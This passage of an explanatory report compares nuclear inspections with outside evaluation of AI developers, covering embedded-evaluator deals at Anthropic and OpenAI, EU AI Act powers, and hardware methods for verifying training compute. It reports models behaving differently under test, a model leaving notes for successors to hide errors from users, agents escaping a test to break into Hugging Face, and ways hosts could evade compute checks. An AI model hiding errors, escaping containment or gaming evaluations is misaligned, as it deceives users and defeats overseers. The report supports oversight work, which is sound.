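Iranian officials also accuse the IAEA of having helped the attackers with its reports. Grossi said he "vigorously" rejected this and that nobody could believe an IAEA report would trigger military action (Massoud, 2025, *UN nuclear chief says inspectors working in Iran*). The Board's finding of non-compliance came only a day before Israel attacked, which explains the suspicion, but Israel must have begun preparing an operation of that size long before the vote.

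Gharibabadi said on 15 November that Iran would not open the damaged sites until its conditions were met and the war was definitively over. Three days later, according to Al-Manar's *Iran, China, Russia Tie IAEA Verification to End of ‘Unprovoked Aggression’*, Iran, Russia and China told the Board that full inspections depended on an end to all attacks and threats of attack, with "credible assurances" that neither would recur. In Syria and Ukraine, inspectors needed safety assurances from whoever controlled the territory. In Iran, the assurances would have to come from the United States and Israel, which can bomb all the sites without controlling any of them. The United States has joined every recent demand that Iran readmit inspectors, while Trump has said he may order further strikes on the places they would visit.

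## AI companies in 2026: outside evaluators admitted by the developer

Evaluators who visit AI companies need the host's permission, as inspectors in Iran do, though they don't need ceasefires or mine clearance. In 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, began admitting embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a company with access to its internal models, records or staff. No law required either company to do so. Each chose its evaluators and negotiated what they could see and publish.

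### What each kind of access reveals

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) grades access by how deeply an evaluator can examine a model, how much the developer reveals about it, and how much time the evaluator has.

With "black-box" access, an evaluator can only send the model questions and read its answers. This can prove that a model is capable of something dangerous, but it is much weaker evidence that a model is safe. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer once in 10,000 attempts. An evaluator who makes 1,000 attempts has less than a 10 percent chance of seeing it:

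1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.095

When a model fails a task, the evaluator may not be able to tell whether it lacked the ability or refused to use it. The developer can help by turning off its safety filters or supplying a version of the model that it has not trained to refuse harmful requests. It can also show the evaluator the model's chain of thought, the text a model produces while working through a problem. Evaluators can also query checkpoints from different stages of training to see when a behaviour first appeared.

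Models may also behave differently when they detect that they are being tested. Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models, found this in earlier work with OpenAI, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. Just as a host in Iraq could clean up a building before inspectors arrived, a model's behavior could mislead evaluators even if its developer was cooperating fully.

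"Grey-box" access adds some of the numbers behind the answers. A language model writes one token, a word or part of a word, at a time, and it calculates a probability for every token that could come next. The probability of a complete answer is the product of these:

P(answer) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

An evaluator who can see the model's output probabilities can calculate how likely a particular dangerous answer is, even if the model never gives it during the test. The result is only a minimum, because the model could word the same answer in many other ways. Grey-box access can also include fine-tuning, which is further training on the evaluator's own examples. This may bring out abilities that safety training had suppressed.

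"White-box" access covers a model's internal workings, including its activations, the numbers it computes at each step between question and answer. Researchers can look for activation patterns associated with lying, or change the activations and observe the effect. They have used such methods on openly published models to uncover harmful behaviour that questioning missed. But as of January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator who had tried them on a model that its developer kept private.

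Training records help explain why a model behaves as it does. In TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research*, John Steidley of Palisade Research, another AI safety group, argues that if a model does well on a test of whether it resists being shut down, only the training data and logs can show whether the developer trained it to pass that test. OpenAI reported that during training its GPT-5.6 Sol model began leaving instructions for future versions to hide errors from users. Someone who tested only the finished model might have seen no sign of this. *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, by METR, a Californian non-profit that evaluates AI models, also proposes checking whether training has suppressed the evidence of worse behaviour without removing its cause.

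Developers have been reluctant to share these records. Charnock and colleagues found no leading company that had given evaluators more than basic facts about its training data, such as which subjects it had excluded.

Their grading does not include interviews, although a conversation may be the quickest way to learn which records to ask for. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, says employees "help you find your blind spots" in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

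Charnock and colleagues combine the other kinds of access into three levels. Access Level 1 is black-box testing with limited information, which they consider suitable for a minor update. Level 2 adds grey-box access and a detailed account of the developer's own tests, for a model significantly more capable than the last. Level 3 adds white-box access, a breakdown of the training data and full internal test reports, for cases where the release decision depends on the results. Levels 1 and 2 allow evaluators at least 20 working days, and Level 3 allows more. In practice, Apollo and the British government's AI Security Institute had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025.

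More of one kind of access does not necessarily make up for less of another. For example, if someone has trained a model to misbehave when a prompt contains a secret phrase, an evaluator who can only ask the model questions would probably miss this, even with a complete copy of the training data.

Deeper access also exposes more of the developer's secrets. Token probabilities can reveal details of a model's design, and an evaluator who works with several companies may carry one company's methods to another. Managed access can reduce these risks, for instance by letting evaluators work through an interface while the model stays on the developer's servers. Evaluators can also limit which of their staff see confidential information. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality, from public to internally siloed.

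Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) argue in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* that both developers and evaluators need privacy. A developer that knows the test questions could train its model to answer them. Embedded evaluators are especially exposed, because a company that issues their laptops can probably see which files they open. New START inspectors were better protected, because they chose which missile to inspect only after the host had made its declarations.

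### From launch reviews to training

OpenAI has let outsiders test early checkpoints since GPT-4, according to its *Strengthening safety with external testing*. But until recently, companies mostly called in reviewers after training was over and shortly before launch.

Other reviewers worked mainly from documents. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) examined Anthropic's claim that the risk of sabotage by two Claude models was very low but not negligible. Anthropic gave METR both the redacted and unredacted versions of its report. METR still had to take many of the company's answers on trust, and it did not think its methods would have worked against a developer trying to game the review. A later Anthropic report relied heavily on unpublished evidence, including an internal staff survey. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*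 (2026) did not cover whether Anthropic was right to leave that evidence unpublished.

In July 2026, a large group of OpenAI's AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, escaped from a cybersecurity test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Reviewers who arrived just before a product launch would have been too late to see this. TecnoAndroid reports that many researchers, including some at Apollo, believe outsiders stationed at OpenAI could have prevented the break-in. That is possible, but the investigators who came afterwards struggled even to work out what had happened.

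The developer admitted three outside evaluators, two from METR and one from another non-profit group. They had two days on site at first and six in total, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). METR wrote in its August report on the incident that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. To read them all between them in six ten-hour days, the three evaluators would each have had to read nearly 400 an hour.

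The investigators delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they said had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three investigators, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. Mother Jones' publisher is suing OpenAI, but these admissions came from the investigators themselves. The admissions suggest that access to training would be of limited use without enough people to examine what it produces.

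METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, also tried embedded evaluation at OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August. Each sent one researcher, who worked with an escort on OpenAI devices that "never left the premises", according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public received a broad summary that OpenAI could redact. The evaluators could not independently reveal any redactions, so readers could not tell whether something important was missing.

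### Anthropic's terms with Accenture and METR

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised embedded evaluators in an essay on 12 September. Six days later the company announced a partnership with the consulting firm Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, would lead the work. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. Faculty's staff will try to make models misbehave, assess whether the models act as intended and test their safeguards. Anthropic promised the evaluators access "comparable to an employee's", including conversations with staff, but said the details were "still being worked out", according to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*.

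Anthropic's arrangement with METR, announced on 15 October, was more definite. Six METR employees received company laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic encouraged its staff to share information with them as they would with a colleague. The six could not access customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. However, Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* says the company will generally try to share design details, after internal approval, when the stakes justify it. METR staff who work with Anthropic on other projects cannot see the embedded team's work.

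Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings. It can require redactions only in narrow categories fixed in advance, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified, but not what was redacted. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) quotes the terms. These terms are a clear improvement on those of the summer pilot at OpenAI.

The improvement seems to have resulted from hard bargaining. Reuters had reported earlier that week that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what evaluators published, and a person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had recently become more open. *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters story carried by NDTV, describes three tiers of evaluator, with METR alone at the top. Evaluators in the middle tier may publish without approval but receive less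 information, while those in the bottom tier need Anthropic's permission to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, began in the bottom tier by reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report.

Anthropic compares METR's team to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs, a security company, objects in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that banks get teams of examiners with decades of practice, and that six people "cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He sells security services, so he has some interest in more auditing, but the Hugging Face investigation supports his point. The comparison also leaves out that bank examiners get their authority from a regulator the bank cannot decide to do without.

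### OpenAI's terms with four evaluators

OpenAI announced its own agreements with four outside evaluators on 16 November. It said the evaluators would receive "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", including checkpoints, source code and training data, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The four groups work under different terms.

Apollo will send six people to OpenAI for four months to investigate subversion, meaning a model covertly working against its developer's intentions. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists the four claims Apollo will test: that training did not reward subversion, that strong tests do not bring it out, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that their reasoning would reveal it. Apollo will see selected unreleased models, training data and records of behaviour that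 OpenAI's monitoring systems flagged. OpenAI may withhold information if sharing it is technically infeasible or would endanger security or intellectual property, but not simply because it is unfavourable.

METR will examine OpenAI's largest run so far of reinforcement learning, training in which a model tries tasks and receives a score for its results. METR can set its own priorities within that run. The two organizations have agreed only provisionally to a second assessment, which would cover the systems that monitor OpenAI's agents.

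According to *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce, a non-profit research lab, will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's internal tests for deception, manipulation and reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the task as intended). It will use a handful of models, including at least one internal model. Transluce may ask for more access during the pilot, and it will publish what it requested and what OpenAI refused.

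Goodfire, a research company that studies the internal workings of AI models, will monitor training runs and help correct unwanted behaviour. Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, but it will also publish findings. Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks much like contract work.

The tables compare the Anthropic and OpenAI arrangements. A dash marks missing information.

| Arrangement | Duration | Team size | Scope | Choice of interviewees |
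|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and METR | — | 6 | Risks, incidents and company practices | Staff may share information as with a colleague, except on restricted subjects |
| Anthropic and Accenture | Investment planned over 5 years | — | Model behaviour and safeguards | Direct contact with employees promised |
| OpenAI and Apollo | 4 months | 6 | Subversion by models | OpenAI chooses; Apollo may suggest people |
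| OpenAI and METR | — | — | One large training run; monitoring systems later | — |
| OpenAI and Transluce | 6 weeks from early December | — | Internal alignment tests | Researchers OpenAI has approved, according to Mother Jones |
| OpenAI and Goodfire | — | — | Model internals during training | — |

| Arrangement | Funding | Redaction | Right to publish | Right to disclose limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
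| Anthropic and METR | METR's own | Narrow categories fixed in advance | Yes, with no veto | Yes, including criticism of redactions |
| Anthropic and Accenture | Anthropic | — | More limited than METR's | — |
| OpenAI and Apollo | — | Confidential information, including evidence for conclusions | Two reports | Yes |
| OpenAI and METR | METR takes no money from AI companies | Confidential information | Yes, after redaction | — |
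| OpenAI and Transluce | No payment; OpenAI covers computing and equipment | Intellectual property and other non-public information | Yes, but only on released models | Yes, including refused requests |
| OpenAI and Goodfire | — | Confidential information | Yes, as the work progresses | — |

The restriction on what Transluce can publish matters more than its short stay, because the public will learn nothing from Transluce about internal models, which may be more capable than those on sale and may have had less safety testing. The full report, including findings on those models, will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which has authority over the company. Transluce can also bring that committee disputes over access.

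The limits on Apollo's interviews are equally important. If an employee who is not on OpenAI's approved list approaches the team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Apollo can publish significant information from an approved employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo may report the refusal. In Darfur, the presence of security officials undermined UN interviews. An OpenAI employee has far less to fear than a villager there, but might still hesitate to criticise a project if OpenAI will hear about the conversation first. METR had proposed in October that developers allow private interviews.

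### The promise of "employee-like access"

On 12 September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised evaluators "employee-like access" in response to Amodei's essay. The November terms fall well short of this. Transluce said in its announcement that its access "is not comparable" to an employee's. In a footnote, OpenAI acknowledged that METR's first assessment would be narrower than the one METR had proposed. METR had said evaluators should ideally be able to use a company's code and infrastructure much as an employee studying the same questions would.

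Von Arx noted that none of the four groups can read OpenAI's internal Slack, where employees discuss their work. She also said only two of them seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. Apollo, too, wants the access an employee would have, including to records that a developer might prefer to hide, and calls its pilot a first step.

OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluation and that it expects to "deepen these relationships over time". It said evaluators can ask to speak to people not on the approved list and can request official statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. OpenAI and Transluce intend to follow the pilot with a broader assessment in early 2027, which gives some support to OpenAI's claim that this is only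 a beginning. But they have not settled the details, and Altman's promise did not mention a trial period.

Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI's announcement cited the White House Accord on Super Intelligence and did not mention Altman's promise. UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access* reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the accord in September and that it includes a pledge of independent evaluation. The Associated Press reported that the accord was voluntary and covered internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. OpenAI's agreements plausibly satisfy that pledge. To Mowshowitz, the omission of Altman's promise suggests that OpenAI is replacing a demanding commitment with an easier one.

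OpenAI's dismissal of three employees who worked on safety added to these doubts. They later said they feared the company was retreating from its promise on embedded evaluators. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for two of the outside evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face attack. He called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back". Boise State Public Radio's account does not include OpenAI's reasons, and the timing alone does not prove that the three were dismissed for supporting outside scrutiny. Evaluators lost a contact who knew both the company's systems and the earlier investigation, and other employees may become more careful about what they say.

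### Independence from the host

More than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, signed a public letter on 18 September about the independence of embedded evaluators. They said AI companies should not own or govern an evaluator or do other significant business with it, and that no payment should depend on its findings.

Accenture's arrangement does not obviously break the rule about payment, because Anthropic's payments need not depend on a favourable report. But a firm that expects years of work from a client has a reason to avoid offending it. Anthropic partly concedes this by saying that in the long term the money should come from "pooled or government sources".

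METR takes no money from AI companies or their executives, but critics such as David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, have questioned its independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned the offer down. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but a future sale would still be worth far more to it than any single assessment.

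The host also influences who inspects it. OpenAI must approve each Transluce employee who takes part, and may screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Those are reasonable grounds, but Iran used a similar power to exclude experienced IAEA inspectors. The IAEA can take repeated refusals to its Board. Transluce can only complain to OpenAI's executives and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, or tell the public.

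### Access by legal power

The European Union's AI Act lets regulators demand access to AI models without the developer's invitation. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Under Article 91, it can demand documents and information from a developer. If these are not enough to judge compliance, or if the Commission needs to investigate a serious risk across the EU, Article 92 lets it evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can request access through an interface or other technical means, including access to source code. A developer that refuses these requests or gives misleading information can be fined up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

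These articles let the Commission make demands of a developer but not search its offices unannounced. Each request must state its purpose and set a deadline, so the developer learns what the Commission is looking for before handing anything over. A developer could dispute a request about a model it uses only internally, because the Act generally exempts research, testing and development that take place before a model reaches the market.

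The EU published a voluntary code of practice to help developers comply with the Act. Companies that sign it agree to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, and at least 20 working days for most evaluations. Transluce's six weeks would meet that standard, since they contain up to 30 working days before subtracting holidays. But Charnock and colleagues point out that the code does not define appropriate access. They think it requires at least Level 1, but acknowledge that others could read it differently.

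Illinois will make audits a legal requirement from 2028. As with the voluntary agreements, how much the audits reveal will depend partly on who chooses the auditor and whether the auditor can examine unreleased models. Lawsuits are another way to get information, because American courts can order a company to hand over relevant documents. In November California sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleged that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents involving a "loss of control". A lawsuit can uncover internal messages that none of OpenAI's evaluators are allowed to read, but usually long after the events.

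The Commission's powers were less than four months old in late November, so there had been little time for results. METR, Redwood and others had all needed an invitation to carry out their evaluations.

### What a developer could still withhold

Even an evaluator with an employee's access would struggle to prove that a company had disclosed everything. OpenAI could give METR every record of its largest reinforcement learning run without mentioning a smaller run that used a riskier method. Few employees know about every project at a large company, so an evaluator with the same access might not either. A whistleblower might reveal a hidden project, and a reliable record of how the company had used its AI chips could expose a gap in its account. Without such checks, evaluators rely on the company to tell them which projects exist.

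Outside evaluators also depend on the host's logs. A developer could delete an embarrassing entry before an evaluator asks for it, or never record the information. Evaluators can compare logs with checkpoints and conversations to find inconsistencies, but OpenAI's terms give the company control over much of that evidence too.

If a developer stopped cooperating, its evaluators would probably lose their accounts, laptops and desks immediately. They could still test the company's public models through ordinary customer accounts, unless the company blocked them. They could examine a model's internal workings only if the developer had already published its weights. They could not observe new training runs, and if the company later readmitted them, they would have to rely on its own records of the period they had missed.

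Evaluators could still tell the public that their access had ended, if their contract allowed it. METR's terms with Anthropic, and Apollo's and Transluce's with OpenAI, protect at least some right to describe the limits of the evaluator's work. That right gives a company a reason to hesitate before refusing a request, although a vague reference to "security" might satisfy many customers.

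## Declared AI data centres: measuring what the chips do

A company or country that had to account for the work of every chip in its known data centres would find it harder to leave a training run undeclared. The IAEA's nuclear accounting rests on the same idea, but its inspectors can still weigh uranium when they arrive. A calculation is over once the chips have done it, so someone has to record it as it happens or repeat it later.

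*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes how such an account could work. The working paper, written for the American research institute RAND, draws on 18 expert interviews. It considers only work that occupies thousands of AI chips for months, so that inspectors can leave smaller users alone.

### What inspectors would have to confirm

Suppose a host declares that it spent June training one model in a particular data centre, and that the model passed a required test of whether it would help someone make biological weapons. Inspectors would need to confirm that the host trained the model with the code and data it declared, and that the model passes the test. They would also need to confirm that the chips did no other large job that month, because the host could otherwise have trained a second model without declaring it.

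Baker and colleagues treat the search for undeclared data centres as a separate task that whistleblowers and intelligence agencies could help with. They point out that a host planning to cheat will try to get past whichever check is least likely to catch it, so a scheme is only about as strong as its weakest check.

To confirm test results, inspectors could run the tests themselves on a trusted cluster, a small group of computers that the inspecting body supplies and secures, in a room the host guards. The host would bring in its model and let inspectors take out only a brief result, such as pass or fail. Inspectors would also have to confirm that this was the model the host actually uses. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, warn that even with a secure room and the right model, tests cannot establish many important properties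 because the science of testing AI is too immature.

### Records made by the chips

A chip with secure boot will start only with approved system software. Baker and colleagues propose that this software write a certificate for every job, stating which code and data produced which model, and sign it with a secret key stored in the chip. The chip could also count its certificates, so that inspectors would notice if the host had deleted one.

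Another feature, Confidential Computing, lets two parties combine encrypted data on a chip that will run only a program they have both approved. Inspectors could use it to test a model without seeing its weights or showing the host the test questions. Britain's AI Security Institute has piloted this with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software.

If the chip's security holds, its records are the most direct evidence available, because the system software can read the code and data themselves. Inspectors might receive only a verdict, which would expose few secrets. But a security flaw could expose everything the chip handles, or let the host forge the certificates.

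Such flaws are common. Intel reported that in 2024 researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in its own and AMD's versions of these technologies. Software updates can fix some, but a flaw in the silicon usually lasts for the life of the chip. Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing 4 million AI chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Only the companies that design and manufacture the chips can build in these features, and under an agreement between the United States and China, each government would distrust some of the other's suppliers.

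Existing chips keep some records. Nvidia's H100, for example, has counters for operations, memory use and power, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026). Nvidia designed them to help engineers find faults, and the host's software can access them, so they are weak evidence if the host wants to deceive inspectors.

If the host barred inspectors, the certificates it had already handed over would remain useful, because anyone with the right public key can check their signatures. No new certificates would arrive, but a counter in the chip's permanent storage would keep rising with every job. If the host later readmitted inspectors, they could read the counter and learn how many jobs they had missed, provided the host still had the chips and had not tampered with them. The IAEA has no such counter for the centrifuges Iran has made since 2022. A cheaper version of the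 scheme keeps the certificates in ordinary memory, which the host could erase by cutting the power.

### Devices that read the traffic

Chips that train a large model together exchange data constantly. A network tap is a device that copies some of this data so that inspectors can compare it with the traffic the declared job should produce. Because the tap is not part of the AI chip, a company that both sides trust could make it, and engineers could fit some versions to existing equipment.

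A tap on the links between individual chips would show the most, but those links can carry about a terabyte a second, and manufacturers would have to redesign them to make room for a tap. Links between servers carry roughly a tenth as much and are easier to reach, although a tap there misses whatever the chips inside one server send each other. Either kind of tap would have to keep only a random sample or process the data as it passes. If the host encrypts the traffic, the tap also needs the key. Nobody has yet worked out a complete method for proving from such samples that a group of chips ran only the declared code.

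*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a more limited device, which would tap every link between the data centre and the outside world and make a hash of everything that enters or leaves. A hash is a short string calculated from data that changes if anyone alters the data. The hashes and the original data would later go to a secure cluster, which would compare them without showing the data to inspectors. The design would not directly stop an undeclared training run, but it would make it harder to get the finished model out of the building. It relies on someone else to check the building for hidden transmitters.

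Scher and Thiergart suggest a way to limit training without reading any data. Chips in a group of 128, for example, could exchange data quickly with each other but only slowly with the rest of the data centre. The slow link could carry users' questions and the model's answers, but not the updates that chips must share when thousands of them train one model. The limit would expose hardly any secrets. It would also prevent permitted training, so it would best suit a data centre that the host says it uses only to run finished models.

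Taps between chips are the most intrusive of these devices because they can capture parts of the model and its training data. Making them would also be a large manufacturing project. A precise account might require a tap or sensor for every AI chip, and one estimate put Nvidia's 2024 shipments of the H100 alone at 1.5 to 2 million.

If the host refused access, the records left to the inspecting body would depend on where it kept its copies. If the copies stayed on site, the host could withhold them, as Iran did with the IAEA's camera recordings. If a tap sent its hashes abroad every day, the inspecting body would have a fixed record up to the last day and could later tell whether the host had altered the matching data. But the host has good reason to forbid a permanent outgoing connection, which is why Baker and colleagues suggest keeping monitoring devices off the internet. Hashes might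 be an acceptable compromise because they are short, so the host could limit how much data leaves the building.

### Measuring the electricity

A sensor clamped around a chip's power cable can help show what kind of work the chip is doing. In training, the chip runs examples through the model, works backwards to calculate how each internal number contributed to the error, and then updates those numbers. Running a finished model involves only the first step. The update depends mainly on the speed of the chip's memory, so the chip briefly draws less current, and this dip helps to identify training.

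Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, tested whether software could identify a chip's work from its electrical current. They made 930 five-second recordings of the current in one Nvidia H200 while it trained or ran 17 AI models or did 25 kinds of other work. Their software distinguished between training a model, running one and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy on models that were new to it.

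They then tried four ways of disguising training. When the software had been given examples of the other three disguises but not the one being tested, it still detected at least 99 percent of the training for three of the four. For the fourth, it detected 48 to 88 percent, depending on the model, and adding a check for the update step raised this to at least 98 percent. The disguises also slowed training by 28 to 69 percent, so a host that escaped detection would still lose time and chip capacity.

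Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, took the opposite approach, recording the permitted work and having software flag anything that looked different, rather than teaching it to recognise training. The software flagged at least 99.9 percent of the five-second stretches that contained prohibited training. On the test day it also caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among permitted work, with a typical delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

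That false alarm rate is excellent for one chip, but if it held across a data centre with 10,000 chips, inspectors would get more than 1,100 false alarms an hour. They could probably ignore isolated alarms, because a large training run would set off alarms on many chips at once, but nobody has tested that. Kimpson's model was also tiny, with 168 million internal numbers, while the models Gargiulo and Kulp used had 4 to 21 billion.

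Kimpson's method depends on an accurate initial recording of the chip's permitted work. If the recording leaves out some of that work, the alarm sounds almost constantly whenever the chip does it, so inspectors can tell that something is wrong. If the host secretly trains a model during the recording, the software may treat training as normal and raise no alarm. Inspectors can test the alarm by running a known training job, but Kimpson found that this does not expose every corrupted recording. Inspectors would therefore need close control of the chips while making the recording.

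Both studies say an outsider can measure the current without the operator's cooperation. This is true in the sense that the chip's software cannot falsify the reading, as it could with the chip's own power counter. But the sensor sits inside the host's building, and Gargiulo and Kulp acknowledge that using it would require physical access and probably continuous on-site monitoring. If the host closes the building, the measurements end, and inspectors keep only the readings they have already taken off site.

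An electricity meter for the whole site is easier to install. If the host is a company, the electricity supplier could keep reporting the total after inspectors had left, but a state that refused inspection could probably stop the supplier from reporting too. Ansari also notes that power use alone can't distinguish AI training from other work, such as a climate simulation, and that no published study had measured how often such monitoring would raise a false alarm.

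Electrical measurements can also reveal secrets. Gargiulo and Kulp cite earlier research that used physical signals from chips to recover the design of AI models and even their weights. In their own tests, they sampled the current 10 million times a second, but accuracy barely fell when they kept only one reading in 256. The host could therefore insist on a much slower sensor, which might reveal less about the model and still identify training.

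### Repeating part of the work

Inspectors may be able to tell from sensor readings that a chip was training, but not which model it trained or on what data. To confirm a declared training run, they could repeat parts of it on the trusted cluster. The host would save checkpoints throughout the run and give inspectors a hash of each one. Inspectors would then choose a segment at random, load the checkpoint saved at its start, train on the declared data and compare the result with the next checkpoint. As with New START's missiles, they must choose only after the host has committed itself, here by handing over the hashes.

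A repeated calculation will rarely match the original to the last digit, because chips differ slightly in how they round numbers. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a procedure that accepts small numerical differences and uses hashes to show that nobody has altered the records. A cryptographic proof could in principle replace the repeated calculation, but *OVIG* (2026) notes that such proofs still take a lot of computation and are hard to use for large models.

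Inspectors would need to repeat only a small part of the run. If the host had falsified 5 percent of the segments, and a false segment always failed the comparison, repeating 60 segments at random would expose at least one with a probability of about 95 percent:

1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.954

Suppose the run took 8 × 10²⁴ operations and the host divided it into 10,000 equal segments. Sixty segments would take about 4.8 × 10²² operations. A trusted cluster of 100 chips, each doing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, would finish them in two weeks.

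A match shows that the declared steps lead to the declared result, but not what else the chips did. A host might also be able to construct a false record that passes. Baker and colleagues list further tests that would make forging a record harder but say it is unclear which would be enough.

This method also requires the host to bring its most valuable secrets, the weights, code and data, into a room with the inspecting body's computers. Few hosts would allow that room to be abroad. If it were on the host's territory and the host refused access, inspectors would probably lose the cluster and everything in it, though they would keep their earlier findings and any hashes they had sent home.

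### A compute account for one month

Suppose a host has declared a data centre with 10,000 AI chips. Each can do 10¹⁵ operations a second at full speed, but in practice they achieve 40 percent of that on average. Thirty days contain 2,592,000 seconds, so the month's total is:

10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.40 × 2,592,000 ≈ 1.04 × 10²⁵ operations

The host declares jobs that add up to 8 × 10²⁴, and inspectors confirm them by repeating samples. That leaves:

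1.04 × 10²⁵ − 8 × 10²⁴ ≈ 2.4 × 10²⁴ operations

The unexplained part is about 23 percent of the total, or a week of computing by the whole data centre. For comparison, the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations.

The host may have an innocent explanation. If the chips had achieved only 31 percent of their full speed instead of 40, the declared jobs would account for everything. Chips sometimes sit idle, break down or wait for data. To test this, inspectors could time the declared work on the trusted cluster to estimate how fast it should have run. They could also check the power readings for the hours when the host says the chips were idle. Baker and colleagues would look for declared jobs that seem unnecessarily slow, or chips that used more power than those jobs needed. Inspectors must also count any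 non-AI work.

If the estimate of the total could be wrong by 10 percent in either direction, or about 1.04 × 10²⁴ operations, the unexplained part would be between 1.3 × 10²⁴ and 3.4 × 10²⁴ operations. Inspectors could still be confident that something was missing. But if the host had left only 10²⁴ operations out of its declaration, the gap would be within the margin of error. The whole data centre could perform that many operations in three days, and about 1,000 chips could perform them in a month.

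One such month would leave the host far below the EU threshold. But if the error always ran in the same direction, as it might with a badly calibrated sensor, the host could hide 10²⁵ operations in about ten months. With 100,000 chips, it could do so in one month. Baker and colleagues wrote in 2025 that leading developers were already approaching hundreds of thousands of chips. Developers also keep finding ways to get the same abilities from less compute, so a fixed margin of error will conceal increasingly capable models. A compute account is therefore much better at ruling out the largest secret projects than dangerous ones of moderate size.

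### How ready the methods are

In November 2024 Scher and Thiergart judged that the vast majority of the methods they reviewed needed years of research. Baker and colleagues wrote in 2025 that a host could probably get around both the chip-based methods and the external devices until there was substantial engineering progress. The funding they list was modest, with $4.1 million in grants in 2024 for FlexHEG, a design that pairs each AI chip with a secure processor to monitor it, and an expected $2 million to $10 million in 2025 for a wider range of hardware. Scher and Thiergart thought that one version of FlexHEG could be ready in under two years and then fitted to existing chips.

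Ansari rated 20 hardware methods in April 2026. The methods a treaty would need most were the least mature. Cloud companies' billing records and rough power monitoring were already usable, but a tamper-resistant counter of operations inside the chip still needed research. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop such a counter, and that it would take another four years to become widespread. If they started at the end of 2026, it would be widespread between 2032 and 2034.

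The experiments with current sensors came later in 2026 and make that layer look more promising. But both used a single H200 hosted by the same company, Amodo Design, and neither took place in a working data centre. It is too early to say whether the results hold for other chips or for thousands of chips at once.

Governments could start sooner with ordinary inspections. Scher and Thiergart suggest that inspectors count the chips in each declared data centre and install cameras to make sure none leave. They argue that greater physical access can often make up for missing technology. That is sensible if the host cooperates, but a scheme that relies on visits loses the most when the host refuses entry.

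### Laws to locate chips

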